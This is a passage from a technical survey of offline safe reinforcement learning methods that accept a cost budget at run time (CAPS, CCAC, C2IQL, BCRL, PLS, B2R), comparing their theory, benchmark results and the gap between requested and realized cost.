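- **The data available near each budget.** A violation at a budget of 10 means something different if the dataset has hundreds of trajectories below that cost than if it has none.
- **Results for each training run.** Averages can conceal one run that fails badly, and the spread between runs is a separate quantity from the spread between episodes.
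- **A control that ignores the budget.** The simplest is the same trained policy with its cost input fixed at one value. If its costs match those of the normal policy, the budget has no effect.

Several experiments already do part of this. Zhang and colleagues listed SaFormer's realized cost beside each budget, and the original CDT paper plotted realized cost against requested cost. Chen and colleagues reported separate results for budgets of 10, 20 and 30, but on only four tasks.

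Evaluations may also need more episodes. DSRL's protocol provides 60 per budget. If costs vary between episodes with a standard deviation as large as the budget, the standard error of the normalized cost is 1/√60, or 0.13. A measured value of 0.95 would then be weak evidence that the true average is below 1. Reducing the standard error to 0.025 would take 1,600 episodes, which requires little computing for a small network in a fast simulator. But TREBI makes only 1.1 decisions per second, so 1,600 episodes of 1,000 steps would take almost 17 days on one graphics processor.

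## 2024–2026: value-based policies that also accept a new budget

Value-based methods can also accept a new budget without retraining. In principle, they have two advantages over conditioned sequence models: they average over lucky and unlucky outcomes instead of imitating lucky episodes, and they can combine the good parts of different trajectories. However, every decision depends on an estimate of future cost, which a fixed dataset may not support. In 2023, Lin and colleagues used two adjustable value-based methods as baselines for TREBI. That same year, *Constraint-Conditioned Policy Optimization for Versatile Safe Reinforcement Learning*, by Yao, Liu and colleagues, addressed the problem for agents that can still interact with their environment. Four new offline methods appeared between December 2024 and March 2026.

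Three of them can use implicit Q-learning (IQL), which Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021) designed to avoid estimating values for actions missing from the data. A Q-function Q(s, a) estimates the total reward that follows action a in state s, and a value function V(s) estimates the total if the agent chooses well. Ordinary Q-learning sets V(s) to the highest Q over all actions, including unrecorded ones whose estimates may be far too high. IQL fits V(s) only to recorded actions, using a squared error with unequal weights. If the weight is 0.9 when V(s) is too low and 0.1 when it is too high, V(s) ends up near the Q of the best recorded actions. Reversing the weights when fitting costs gives an estimate of the lowest achievable cost. The policy imitates the recorded actions, giving more weight to those with a higher Q.

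### CAPS: a bold policy and a cautious one

Constraint-adaptive policy switching (CAPS), from Chemingui and colleagues, trains one policy to maximize reward and another to minimize cost. It can include intermediate policies, but the main tests used only these two. Four policies did somewhat better, and eight added little. CAPS also learns two Q-functions, Q_r(s, a), which estimates the future reward if the reward-maximizing policy takes over after action a, and Q_c(s, a), which estimates the future cost if the cost-minimizing policy takes over instead.

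At each step, the program does the following:

1. It computes the action that each policy would take in the current state.
2. It keeps an action only if the cost so far plus Q_c(s, a) is at most κ.
3. It executes the remaining action with the highest Q_r. If none remains, it executes the one with the lowest Q_c.

Suppose the budget is 10 and the agent has incurred a cost of 6. The bold action has a Q_c of 3 and the cautious action a Q_c of 1, so both fit within the remaining budget of 4, and the program takes the bold one if it has a higher predicted reward. If the cost so far were 8, only the cautious action would fit.

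This rule tends to use up the budget early. If the bold policy incurs a cost of 1 per step and the cautious policy incurs none, a budget of 10 allows ten bold steps, followed by 990 cautious ones in a 1,000-step episode. CAPS would do this even if the same cost could earn much more reward later in the episode, because Q_r does not depend on the budget.

### What the CAPS guarantee requires

Chemingui and colleagues prove a bound on expected cost under three conditions. Q_c must give the lowest achievable future cost exactly. The policy must choose an action whose Q_c fits the remaining budget, or the lowest-cost action if none fits, which CAPS does by design. Finally, for any action, the lowest achievable future cost must differ by at most ε between the possible next states. Then, for an episode of T steps,

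expected cost ≤ max(κ, V_c(s₀)) + Tε,

where V_c(s₀) is the lowest achievable expected cost from the starting state. In a deterministic environment ε is zero, so CAPS meets any achievable budget. In a 1,000-step episode, an ε of 0.01 adds 10 to the bound and an ε of 1 adds 1,000.

When transitions are random, an action can pass the check and the agent can still exceed its budget on average. For example, under a budget of 10, an action leads with equal chance to a good state, from which the agent can finish at no cost, or a bad state, from which it must incur 20. Q_c is 10, so the action passes. In the good state, the agent still has its full budget and may use all of it for extra reward. If it does, its average cost is 15.

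### CAPS at one budget at a time

With results averaged over three budgets, as is usual, CAPS was safe on 34 of the 38 DSRL tasks with IQL and on 30 with SAC+BC, an algorithm that penalizes departures from the recorded actions. CDT was safe on about half. On the Safety-Gymnasium tasks, CDT had a higher average return than CAPS with IQL (54 against 36), but also a higher average normalized cost (1.66 against 0.72).

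Chemingui and colleagues also counted safe tasks at individual budgets. The first figure in each row is the budget for Bullet-Safety-Gym and MetaDrive, and the second is the budget for Safety-Gymnasium.

| Budgets | CAPS with IQL | CAPS with SAC+BC | CDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 10 | 18 | 15 | 11 |
| 10 and 20 | 28 | 24 | 16 |
| 15 and 30 | 31 | 29 | 19 |
| 20 and 40 | 33 | 32 | 20 |
| 30 and 60 | 33 | 34 | 22 |
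| 40 and 80 | 33 | 35 | 25 |

CAPS was safe on more tasks than CDT at every budget, but it was safe on far fewer tasks at the tightest budgets than at looser ones. Chen and colleagues found CAPS safe on 21 tasks with a budget of 10 throughout, which is between the counts in the first two rows, as expected.

These counts don't show that CAPS used its budget, since a policy with a constant cost also passes more tests as the budget rises. On CarGoal1, where a car drives to goals among hazards, CAPS with IQL had an average normalized cost of 0.38. A constant cost of 13 at budgets of 20, 40 and 80 would give the same average. The cautious policy alone had a cost of about 15 on this task, so CAPS may have behaved almost identically at all three budgets and would probably have exceeded a budget of 10.

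Part of the reason may be that the two policies share most of their network. When they were trained separately with IQL on CarGoal1, the cautious policy incurred a cost of about 10 and the bold one about 25. Sharing raised the cautious policy's return, which improved the overall results, but also raised its cost. CAPS can stay within a tight budget only if its cautious policy has a low enough cost.

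Q_c estimates costs under the cautious policy, so Chemingui and colleagues also tried training separate cost and reward estimates for each policy. The new cost estimates exceeded the budget so often that the agent kept falling back on the lowest-cost action and earned little reward. Replacing only the reward estimates made little difference. The agent uses reward estimates only to rank actions, but it compares cost estimates with the budget, so their values must be accurate.

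### CCAC: the budget as an input to every network

*Constraint-Conditioned Actor-Critic for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Guo, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) introduces CCAC, which trains a single policy π(a | s, κ) that takes the budget κ as an input, as CDT does. CCAC also gives the budget to both Q-functions. As in CDT, κ is the cost-to-go, so the cost incurred at each step is subtracted from it. The networks are small and are conditioned only on the current state and budget, not on history or a requested return.

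Policy training maximizes Q_r subject to Q_c ≤ κ for every budget κ in the data. A network takes the budget as input and outputs the Lagrange multiplier that enforces the limit, so one training run can learn a different penalty for each budget.

The dataset contains few examples of any given state at any given budget, so CCAC creates more. A generator network produces new state-action pairs for a budget, and a classifier estimates whether each pair would exceed it. CCAC labels the classifier's training data by comparing a recorded cost-to-go with a randomly drawn budget, so a pair with a cost-to-go of 12 is unsafe under a budget of 10 and safe under 15. Training then raises Q_c for generated pairs that the classifier marks as unsafe, which steers the policy away from them. Without the generator and classifier, costs rose substantially.

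These labels have the same weakness as sequence models, because a recorded cost-to-go includes the behavior policy's later mistakes. In the earlier example of trips through a junction, the first half of one trip incurs no cost but has a cost-to-go of 10. The classifier would learn to mark that half as unsafe under a budget of 5, even though the junction has a zero-cost exit.

Guo and colleagues tested CCAC on nine robot tasks with a budget of 5 or 10. It was safe on all nine, with an average normalized cost of 0.39, while CDT was safe on three and averaged 1.84. The two methods had almost equal average returns. CCAC's budget gaps ranged from −6.8 to about −1.4, so it left much of the budget unused on some tasks. In a separate sweep over several budgets, its realized cost rose with the budget and stayed below it.

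Two further tests used budgets outside the training data:

- **A budget that rises mid-episode.** Recorded budgets only ever fall, because they are costs-to-go. When Guo and colleagues doubled the budget halfway through an episode, CCAC continued to earn reward and stayed within the new limit. This is the easier direction, since a policy that ignores an increase remains safe. A sudden cut would be a harder test.
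- **A budget below every recorded cost.** They removed all trajectories below a certain cost, retrained the policies and requested half that cost. CCAC's average normalized cost was 0.25 and CDT's was 2.41. SaFormer had also exceeded such budgets until it collected new episodes. Guo and colleagues attribute CCAC's success to stitching, since trajectories that are unsafe as a whole still contain safe parts.

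### C2IQL: converting discounted costs into totals

Most value-based methods discount future costs, which keeps their estimates stable, but a budget usually limits the undiscounted total. As with TREBI, discounting gives late violations very little weight, so a policy that compares discounted cost with the budget can badly underestimate their cost.

*C2IQL* (Liu, Li and Zhang, 2025) uses a separate network to estimate the undiscounted total cost from discounted values. It extends IQL by estimating costs for the same implicit policy that the reward values describe, and it takes the budget as a condition so that the budget can change after training. On DSRL tasks, Liu, Li and Zhang found higher rewards than the baselines, with costs within the limit under different budgets. However, the conversion adds another learned estimate, because cost sequences with the same discounted value can have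 different totals and the network has to infer the likely total from the data.

### Budget-conditioned reachability

Like CAPS, Brahmanage and Kumar's BCRL first estimates the lowest achievable future cost, Q_c(s, a), and allows an action under a remaining budget δ only if Q_c(s, a) ≤ δ. CAPS applies this test when the policy runs, whereas BCRL builds it into the training data. For each recorded action, BCRL draws a random budget between Q_c(s, a) and a maximum, attaches it to the state and calculates the budget for the next state. IQL then learns a reward-maximizing policy from these examples. An action with a Q_c of 8 appears only with budgets of 8 and above, so the policy has no example of it at a budget of 5. The reward values also take the budget as an input, so unlike CAPS, BCRL can learn to save budget for later. BCRL does not check actions at run time, so safety depends on the policy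 staying close to its examples.

Random environments require a different countdown, so BCRL sets the next budget to V_c(s′) + (δ − Q_c(s, a))/γ, where V_c(s′) is the lowest achievable cost from the next state and γ is the discount factor. In the example of the good and bad states, with γ = 1, the new budget is 0 in the good state and 20 in the bad one. The agent can no longer incur 10 units of cost in the good state, so its average cost is 10 instead of 15. Brahmanage and Kumar prove that this rule keeps expected discounted cost within any achievable budget if the cost estimates are exact, though individual episodes can still exceed it. The benchmark gives little evidence that the new rule is necessary, because BCRL with a simple countdown was also safe on all 21 Safety-Gymnasium tasks.

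### Three of the methods on the same tasks

Brahmanage and Kumar compared BCRL with CDT, CAPS and CCAC on DSRL. Each cell gives the average return, then the normalized cost averaged over three budgets.

| Method | Safety-Gymnasium | Bullet-Safety-Gym | MetaDrive | Safe tasks, of 38 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | 54; 1.06 | 68; 1.04 | 42; 0.80 | 21 |
| CAPS with IQL | 36; 0.76 | 57; 0.86 | 38; 0.54 | 34 |
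| CCAC | 41; 3.18 | 54; 1.07 | −6; 0.07 | 22 |
| BCRL | 38; 0.57 | 58; 0.67 | 69; 0.81 | 38 |

The result for CAPS is well supported. CAPS failed on the same four tasks in what appears to be a fresh run, since its scores differ slightly from the original ones.

CCAC did much worse than in its own paper, but the results are compatible because its failures were on tasks that Guo and colleagues had not used. It was again safe on all nine of its original tasks. It exceeded the averaged budget on 14 of the 16 navigation tasks, and on the driving tasks it incurred almost no cost but earned less reward than the worst recorded trajectory. The cause may be one that Guo and colleagues had warned about, that generating data could become a bottleneck when states and actions have more dimensions.

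The methods also differed in a simulator that replayed recorded ship traffic from the Singapore Strait. The human captains came too close to another vessel in 30% of cases. BCRL lowered this rate to 26% and reached its destination 88% of the time. CAPS lowered it to 23% but reached its destination only 73% of the time, and CCAC lowered it to 11% but never reached its destination.

### Compared with conditioned sequence models

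| Method | What it must learn | Main sources of error | Control over the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | Which actions preceded each return and cost | Luck, and requests that are rare or absent in the data | Any number, but less reliable where data are sparse |
| CAPS | A bold policy, a cautious policy and their values | The cost estimate, and random changes of state | Any number, but only two actions to choose from at each step |
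| CCAC | A policy and values for all budgets, a generator and a classifier | Generated examples and their safety labels | Any number, including some below the recorded costs |
| C2IQL | Values for reward and cost, and a conversion to total cost | The conversion, and the cost estimate behind it | Any number, as an input |
| BCRL | The lowest achievable cost, then a policy for all budgets | The cost estimate, and actions outside the allowed set | Any number above the lowest achievable cost |

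All four value-based methods accept a budget of 17 or 20, but they may behave the same under both. CAPS changes its action only when a cost estimate crosses the remaining budget. The other three can adjust more gradually because the budget is an input to the policy, but an average over three budgets can't show whether they do.

CDT doesn't need to estimate future cost when it runs, so it avoids the errors that made CAPS so conservative when it used separate cost estimates. It can also use recent history when the current state omits relevant information, and the user can request a lower return. A diffusion planner such as TREBI needs a cost estimate, but it produces a trajectory segment that a program can check before the agent acts. These advantages matter most where outcomes are predictable and the dataset already contains good trajectories near the requested cost. Value-based methods should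 do better in theory where outcomes depend heavily on chance, or where the data contain only parts of a good trajectory.

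## 2025–2026: measuring, bounding and correcting the gap between requested and realized cost

When a user requests a cost of 20 from a trained CDT policy, the realized cost may be near zero, about 20 or more than 40, depending on the task. In May 2025, Wachi and colleagues plotted realized cost against requested cost for several trained policies. Some exceeded the request, some stayed far below it, and some did both at different requests. Their paper also gives a theorem about the size and shape of the gap between the two, and presents Provably Lifetime Safe Reinforcement Learning (PLS), a method that measures the gap in live episodes and changes the request to compensate. A theorem published in February 2026 relates the gap to how often the requested return and cost occur together in the data.

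### CDT's gaps on nine tasks

Wachi and colleagues trained CDT with its original settings on nine DSRL tasks and tested the same policies at budgets of 20 and 40, always requesting the highest return in the dataset. The table shows realized costs, converted from their normalized costs. In the "Velocity" tasks, a robot has to keep to a speed limit.

| Task | Normalized cost, budget 20 | Realized cost, budget 20 | Realized cost, budget 40 |
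|---|---|---|---|
| Ant-Circle | 2.23 | 44.6 | 31.6 |
| Drone-Circle | 1.12 | 22.4 | 40.0 |
| Car-Circle | 0.98 | 19.6 | 39.6 |
| Ant-Run | 0.90 | 18.0 | 44.0 |
| Ant-Velocity | 0.36 | 7.2 | 32.4 |
| Drone-Run | 0.34 | 6.8 | 35.6 |
| Hopper-Velocity | 0.12 | 2.4 | 22.4 |
| HalfCheetah-Velocity | 0.03 | 0.6 | 2.0 |
| Walker2d-Velocity | 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.0 |

At a budget of 20, CDT was safe on seven of the nine tasks, with an average normalized cost of 0.68. But the average size of the budget gap was 12.5, more than half the budget, and at a budget of 40 it was 13.4. The realized cost stayed within one unit of both budgets only on Car-Circle. On Walker2d-Velocity, the budget had no visible effect.

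The strangest result was on Ant-Circle, where doubling the budget lowered the realized cost. Liu and colleagues had found that CDT's realized cost rose with the requested cost on all five of their original tasks, which did not include Ant-Circle. CDT also did poorly on Ant-Circle in other groups' tests. Its normalized cost was 1.54 in *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, averaged over three budgets, and 1.25 in *Q-learning Penalized Transformer for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, at a budget of 10.

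Part of the gap may come from the requested return, since the highest return in a dataset is often infeasible at a cost of 20. Each figure in the table therefore applies to a particular combination of requested return and requested cost, and a lower requested return might have given a different realized cost.

The figures may also depend on the particular networks trained. Wachi and colleagues report a standard deviation of 0.00 for CDT's normalized cost on Ant-Circle over five runs, at both budgets. Five separately trained networks would be unlikely to agree so closely, so the deviations probably understate how much the gap would change if someone trained CDT again.

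### Luck, fit and limited data

The theorem in the PLS work concerns a policy that receives a pair of requests z, one for return and one for cost. For each of the two,

realized − requested = (H²/√n) · F(z) + bias + remainder.

H is the number of steps in an episode, and n is the number of trajectories in the dataset. F is a smooth random function with a mean of zero. The theorem bounds the bias, and the remainder shrinks faster than 1/√n.

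The proof accounts for three errors. The ideal conditioned policy can miss its targets because of luck, and the best policy the network can represent may differ from this ideal. These two errors make up the bias. The third error arises because training on a limited dataset produces a network that is close to the best one but not identical to it, and this error gives the term with F.

F is random only because the training trajectories are a random sample, and it is fixed once training ends. Running more test episodes measures the gap more precisely but doesn't shrink it. Four times as much training data would halve this part of the gap. An earlier worst-case bound by Brandfonbrener and colleagues shrinks only with the fourth root of the amount of data, so halving it takes 16 times as much.

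The theorem is more useful for understanding how the gap varies with the request than for estimating its size. With 1,000 trajectories of 200 steps, H²/√n is about 1,265, so a gap of 10 corresponds to an F of only 0.008. The theorem doesn't establish whether F is that small for a given network and task. But if the policy's behavior changes smoothly with the request, so does F, and similar requests have similar gaps. A test at one request then gives information about nearby requests, and PLS uses this.

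The bias can be large as well. If rewards and costs have no small random variations, the part due to luck is at most

2CH²ε/η.

ε limits the chance of a surprise at each step. η is the density of the requested pair at the start of an episode, meaning the probability of an outcome near that pair per unit of return and per unit of cost. C is the highest density that the pair reaches at any point in any episode, or 1 if that is larger. Suppose that outcomes spread evenly over a range of 10 units of return and 10 units of cost, so that η is 0.01. With 100 steps, one surprise per thousand steps and C = 1, the bound is 2,000, although an episode can cost at most 100. To bring the bound down to 10, surprises would have to occur less than once in 200,000 steps. C is often above 1, because final totals become easier to predict as an episode nears its end, and this makes the bound weaker still.

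The theorem rests on several assumptions:

- The environment is nearly deterministic, apart from small variations in reward and cost.
- The density of the requested pair is above zero at the start, is finite throughout the episode, and changes little between neighboring pairs.
- The network can come close to the ideal policy, and training has a single best solution. Wachi and colleagues concede that the second condition looks restrictive for transformers, where many settings can produce the same behavior, but a tiny added penalty on the network's settings can enforce it.
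- The data are independent episodes from one behavior policy, and the network sees the whole history of the current episode.

CDT departs from the last assumption in practice. It takes only ten steps as input, and it is trained on thinned datasets with relabeled copies added. The cost labels of those copies are upper limits, so the relabeling may be one reason why seven of the nine costs in the table were under the budget of 20. A random term with a mean of zero would not favor costs below the budget over costs above it.

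### Joint coverage

The other theorem, in *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, extends the 2022 bound on returns to pairs of return and cost. Its main condition is that, from every starting state, the behavior policy has probability at least α of producing exactly the requested return and cost in the same episode. This probability is the joint coverage of the request.

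Joint coverage of return and cost can be much lower than coverage of either alone. Suppose 100 of 1,000 recorded episodes have the requested return and 100 have the requested cost. If the two were unrelated, about ten episodes would have both. If high returns usually come with high costs, a request for a high return and a low cost might match one episode or none.

The other assumptions are those of the 2022 bound, except that ε now covers surprises in the cost as well, and the program counts down both requests. Then

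requested return − expected return ≤ K · ε · (1/α + 2) · H²

requested cost − expected cost ≤ K · ε · (1/α + 2) · H².

K is a constant with no stated value. The table shows the right-hand side for K = 1 and episodes of 100 steps. If each step costs at most 1, these episodes can cost at most 100.

| Joint coverage α | One surprise per 1,000 steps | One surprise per 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 3 |
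| 0.5 | 40 | 4 |
| 0.05 | 220 | 22 |
| 0.005 | 2,020 | 202 |

With a joint coverage of 0.05 and one surprise per thousand steps, the bound is 220, more than twice the largest possible cost, so it doesn't rule out any possible cost. Even if every recorded episode had exactly the requested return and cost, the bound would still be 30. The theorem is informative only for short episodes, very predictable environments, or both.

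The same paper also reports experiments relevant to dataset coverage, in which CDT was retrained after the highest-return trajectories were removed from the datasets of the five speed-limit tasks. Its normalized cost, averaged over the five tasks and three budgets, rose from 0.15 with all the data to 0.48 without the top 20% and 0.69 without the top 40%. The highest cost was on HalfCheetah, where it rose from 0.04 to 1.64. On Walker2d, cost rose from 0.03 to 0.86 as the dataset shrank to 70%, then fell to 0.00 at 60%.

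Another test kept only the trajectories with the highest and lowest returns. On Hopper, CDT's normalized cost was 1.50 when the top and bottom fifths remained but 0.27 when only the top and bottom tenths did. Poorer data tended to raise the cost, though not steadily. This is weak support for the theorem, which concerns the gap between requested and realized cost. With the full datasets, CDT's cost was far below its budgets, so a higher cost often narrowed this gap.

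### Exact matches are rare

The return of a simulated robot is a sum of hundreds of decimal numbers, so two episodes almost never have exactly the same return. For nearly any request on such a task, α is zero and the bound is infinite.

Wachi and colleagues avoid this problem by using a density in place of the probability of an exact match. They describe their result as complementary to that of Brandfonbrener and colleagues, since each applies where the other does not. But strictly speaking, neither theorem covers tasks with a continuous return and a whole-number cost, which are among the most common in the benchmark. An example is a walking robot that incurs a cost of 1 at each step above a speed limit. Any exact return has probability zero, which rules out Brandfonbrener and colleagues' theorem. Wachi and colleagues' theorem requires return and cost to have a finite joint density, but the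 density is infinite at whole-number costs because each one's probability is concentrated at a single point.

Rounding the returns, for example to the nearest 10, would create exact matches. But the countdown would no longer fit the labels exactly, since the rewards at each step are not multiples of 10. A theorem for rounded returns would have to allow for this extra error.

### The side of the budget that matters

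The cost inequality in *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* limits how far the expected cost can fall below the requested cost. If the request is 10 and the right-hand side is 4, the inequality guarantees an expected cost of at least 6. A policy with an expected cost of 90 also satisfies it, because 10 − 90 is −80, which is less than 4. This direction is correct for returns, where the user worries about getting too little, but the inequality as stated does not protect against costs that are too high.

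The proof in the appendix supports a stronger result than the one stated. It derives the return inequality in full but describes the cost argument only as analogous. The return argument bounds the probability that the policy misses its targets at all, then multiplies that probability by H, the most a miss can change the total when each step counts for at most 1. This holds for misses in either direction, so it limits overspending as well as underspending. The 2022 proof by Brandfonbrener and colleagues has the same property.

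However, a step in both proofs needs repair. They allow a small error in the probability of each possible action sequence, then assume that all these errors add up to no more than a single one. With two possible actions and 100 steps, there are 2¹⁰⁰ sequences, so the total could be far larger than a single error.

The proof by Wachi and colleagues for continuous outcomes avoids this by weighting the error in each state by the density of the requested outcome there. The same idea works for exact matches. Let w be the probability that the behavior policy hits both remaining targets exactly from a given state, and let m be the probability that the conditioned policy misses at least one of them from there. The argument runs backward through the episode:

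1. At the end of the episode, w × m is 0. If the episode has hit both targets then m is 0, and otherwise w is 0.
2. In a deterministic environment, the product at any step would be an average of its values at the next step. Surprises can raise it by at most 2ε per step.
3. At the start of the episode, w × m is therefore at most 2εH. Since w is at least α there, m is at most 2εH/α.
4. A miss changes the total cost by at most H, so the budget gap, whether positive or negative, is at most 2εH²/α.

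For the example with a joint coverage of 0.05, this bound gives 400 instead of 220. The value is no more useful, but the bound has the same form as the published one, agrees with it when K is 2, and covers the case in which the policy exceeds its budget.

*Q-learning Penalized Transformer for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, from September 2026, bounds how far the policy's expected cost can exceed an optimal policy's, which is already the direction safety requires. If the optimal policy keeps to the budget, this also limits the violation, but it doesn't compare the realized cost with the requested cost. The bound also assumes separate coverage of return and cost, which would be 10% each in the example of 1,000 episodes. This is too weak for a policy that receives both requests at once, because the ideal policy is undefined if the requested return and cost never occur together.

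### Changing the request to get the right cost

PLS leaves the policy as it is and looks for a better request. Suppose that a policy's realized cost is always about one and a half times the requested cost. A user with a budget of 20 should then request about 13. If the realized cost is only half the request, the user could ask for 40. The real relationship is rarely so simple, and it also depends on the requested return, so PLS estimates it from live episodes:

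1. It trains CDT on the dataset and then keeps the network fixed.
2. It takes a list of candidate pairs of requested return and cost, including at least one that the user already knows to be safe.
3. It runs 20 live episodes with one of the safe pairs and records the average return and cost.
4. It uses all the measurements so far to predict the return and cost of every other candidate, with a margin of uncertainty.
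5. It adds candidates to the safe set if even a pessimistic prediction of their cost is within the budget.
6. It repeats steps 3 to 5. At first it tests uncertain candidates that could enlarge the safe set, and later those that might have the highest return.

The predictions come from two Gaussian processes, one for return and one for cost. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions, here smooth ones. After a few measurements, it gives each untested request a predicted value and a standard deviation, which is small near tested requests and large far from them. The theorem about F justifies this choice because it describes the gap as a draw from a Gaussian process plus a small bias. The theorem allows the errors in return and cost to be correlated, but PLS ignores this correlation for simplicity.

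The pessimistic prediction is the predicted cost plus k standard deviations, where

k = √(2 ln(N j² π² / (6Δ))).

N is the number of candidates, j is the current round number, Δ is the acceptable probability of failure, and π is the mathematical constant. With 100 candidates, in the tenth round and with Δ = 0.05, k is about 5. Under a budget of 20, a candidate with a predicted cost of 12 and a standard deviation of 1 has a pessimistic cost of 17 and joins the safe set. If the standard deviation is 2, the pessimistic cost is 22, and the candidate stays out of the set until tests of nearby requests reduce the uncertainty.

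Wachi and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − Δ, every request that PLS tries has an expected cost within the budget. They also prove that PLS eventually finds a request whose return is close to the best any safe request can achieve. Both results assume that the Gaussian processes describe the true relationship correctly, and both concern the average cost, so single episodes can still exceed the budget. Wachi and colleagues also point out that a nearly optimal request doesn't guarantee a nearly optimal policy, because the search is limited to what the trained network can already do.

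In theory, PLS uses a constant L that limits how quickly cost can change from one request to another. A candidate counts as safe if the pessimistic cost of a known safe request, plus L times its distance from the candidate, is within the budget. The experiments simplify this by setting L to 0. Taken literally, the rule would then make every candidate safe once one was, so the program presumably checks each candidate's pessimistic cost directly. Safety then depends on how well the Gaussian process predicts unmeasured costs. Wachi and colleagues acknowledge that an accurate model is not always possible and that a few unsafe deployments may occur. In their tests, PLS stayed within the budget in most rounds and recovered quickly when it did not.

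### Results at budgets of 20 and 40

PLS met both budgets on all nine tasks. At each budget, each of the six comparison methods exceeded the limit on at least one task. PLS and CDT had the same network design and training settings, so they differed mainly in the choice of request. The table shows selected results, with returns scaled so that 100 is the highest return in the dataset.

| Task | Budget | CDT, return | CDT, normalized cost | PLS, return | PLS, normalized cost |
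|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant-Circle | 20 | 47 | 2.23 | 41 | 0.77 |
| Drone-Circle | 20 | 60 | 1.12 | 59 | 0.90 |
| Hopper-Velocity | 20 | 68 | 0.12 | 83 | 0.42 |
| Walker2d-Velocity | 20 | 80 | 0.01 | 79 | 0.00 |
| Ant-Run | 20 | 72 | 0.90 | 78 | 0.77 |
| Ant-Run | 40 | 72 | 1.10 | 70 | 0.54 |
| Ant-Velocity | 40 | 97 | 0.81 | 99 | 0.49 |

PLS gave up little reward for safety compared with CDT. At a budget of 20, its return was one point lower on three tasks and six points lower on Ant-Circle, where CDT's cost was more than twice the budget. Its return was higher on the other five tasks, and its average across all nine was 74, against 72 for CDT. At a budget of 40, the averages were 78 and 75. On Ant-Circle, PLS trailed CCAC, the value-based method of Guo and colleagues, by more than it trailed CDT. CCAC earned a return of 62 there while exceeding the budget of 20 by 24%.

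PLS did not generally bring the realized cost close to the budget. The average size of its gap was 8.4 at a budget of 20, less than CDT's 12.5, but 18.4 at a budget of 40, more than CDT's 13.4. In every case, its realized cost was below the budget. This is consistent with its aim of maximizing return below the limit. Leaving part of the budget unused does no harm if using it would not increase the return. On Ant-Velocity, for example, PLS achieved a slightly higher return than CDT at a much lower cost.

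The Ant-Run results suggest that the search can miss good requests. Under a budget of 20, PLS found a request with a return of 78 and a realized cost of about 15. Under the looser budget of 40, it chose one with a return of 70 and a realized cost of about 22. Wachi and colleagues used the same trained policy at both budgets, so the first request would have been better on both counts. Reusing the measurements would help, because the relationship between requested and realized values doesn't depend on the budget. A user who had tested a policy under one budget could then set another with few or no new episodes, at least within the range already tested.

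PLS also cannot produce behavior that the network lacks. On Walker2d-Velocity, its realized cost was zero at both budgets, and CDT's was nearly zero. If a policy exceeds its budget at every requested cost, PLS has no safe starting point.

### Live episodes and a safe start

PLS loses part of the advantage of offline learning because its final choice of request depends on trials in the real environment. Testing each candidate takes 20 episodes, so testing 30 would take 600. That is far fewer than a policy would need to learn the task by trial and error, because PLS adjusts only two numbers. But 20 episodes are a small sample if most of the cost comes from rare events.

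The need for a safe start is harder to satisfy. Wachi and colleagues consider it a mild assumption, because a user can begin by requesting a low return and a low cost. In their tests, the initial requested costs were between 0 and 5. But requesting a lower cost may not always make the policy safer. In their own measurements, CDT's realized cost on Ant-Circle was higher for a requested cost of 20 than for one of 40. In a random environment, requesting a very low cost can also lead the policy to imitate risky actions that happened to incur little cost in the data. Without a simulator, a user would need other evidence that the first request is safe, such as a trial in which a person can intervene.

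The comparison with CDT also favors PLS, which could learn from live episodes, while CDT had to use the highest recorded return and the budget as its requests. People often make such adjustments by hand. *Q-learning Penalized Transformer for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* reports its own runs of CDT at a budget of 10. Where the normalized cost could be kept below 1, it reports the configuration with the highest reward. CDT was safe on 23 of 38 tasks, and on ten of these its normalized cost was between 0.94 and 1.00. On Walker2d-Velocity it was 0.97, or a realized cost of about 10, whereas Wachi and colleagues measured almost no cost on the same task under a budget twice as large. A cluster of results just below the limit is what one would expect when researchers choose settings after seeing the costs. PLS automates a similar search and tries to stay within the budget throughout.

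## September 2025: training the budget as a ceiling instead of a target

A user who gives CDT a budget of 10 usually wants the highest return available at any cost up to 10. But CDT learns mainly from labels of each episode's actual cost, so it tends to imitate episodes that cost about 10. Boundary-to-Region supervision (B2R), which Su and colleagues presented at NeurIPS in 2025, changes the training data so that a cost token of 10 means "at most 10". This makes the policy safer on most benchmark tasks, but with the basic form of B2R, each trained network works for only one budget.

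### A goal and a limit

In a constrained problem, cost determines which policies are acceptable and reward ranks the acceptable ones. Su and colleagues argue that Decision Transformer and its successors ignore this difference by treating return-to-go and cost-to-go as two targets to match. The user then has to guess which return is compatible with which cost, and much of the safe data goes unused. If 300 of 1,000 recorded episodes cost 10 or less but only five cost close to 10, a policy given a target cost of 10 learns mostly from those five.

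Those five are also risky to copy, because a small error can break the limit, whereas a small error in return only loses some reward. Su and colleagues illustrate this with a simplified driving task that rewards speed but penalizes speeds above 10. A policy trained only on driving at exactly 10 kept overcorrecting and often exceeded the limit. B2R also learned from slower driving and held a steady speed below 10. Liu and colleagues had seen a similar problem in 2023 when they imitated drone trajectories with costs close to the budget.

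### Filtering and shifting

B2R prepares the dataset for a budget κ and then trains a transformer much like CDT's:

1. It deletes every trajectory whose total cost C(τ) is above κ.
2. It adds κ − C(τ) to every cost-to-go label of each remaining trajectory, and leaves the states, actions and return labels alone.
3. It trains the network to predict the recorded actions from the last ten steps, or the last three in the driving tasks.

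With κ = 10, a trajectory that cost 4 has all its labels raised by 6. Its first label becomes 10 and its last becomes 6, the part of the budget that it left unspent. The table applies this to the toy dataset from the discussion of CDT:

| Trajectory | Cost | Return | Shift | First label | Last label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 60 | +6 | 10 | 6 |
| B | 7 | 80 | +3 | 10 | 3 |
| C | 10 | 75 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
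| D | 30 | 110 | deleted | – | – |

All three remaining trajectories now match a budget of 10, and the requested return selects among them. A request for 80 selects B, and one for 60 selects A. CDT applied the same shift only to copies of its best safe trajectories, and it paired those copies with returns too high for the budget. It also kept the original labels of all four trajectories, including D.

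B2R has no such copies for impossible returns. Nothing in its data matches a request for a return of 110 at a budget of 10, so the network has to extrapolate. It can't imitate D, which has been deleted, but Su and colleagues still warn that requesting too high a return can push a policy into behavior that the data do not cover.

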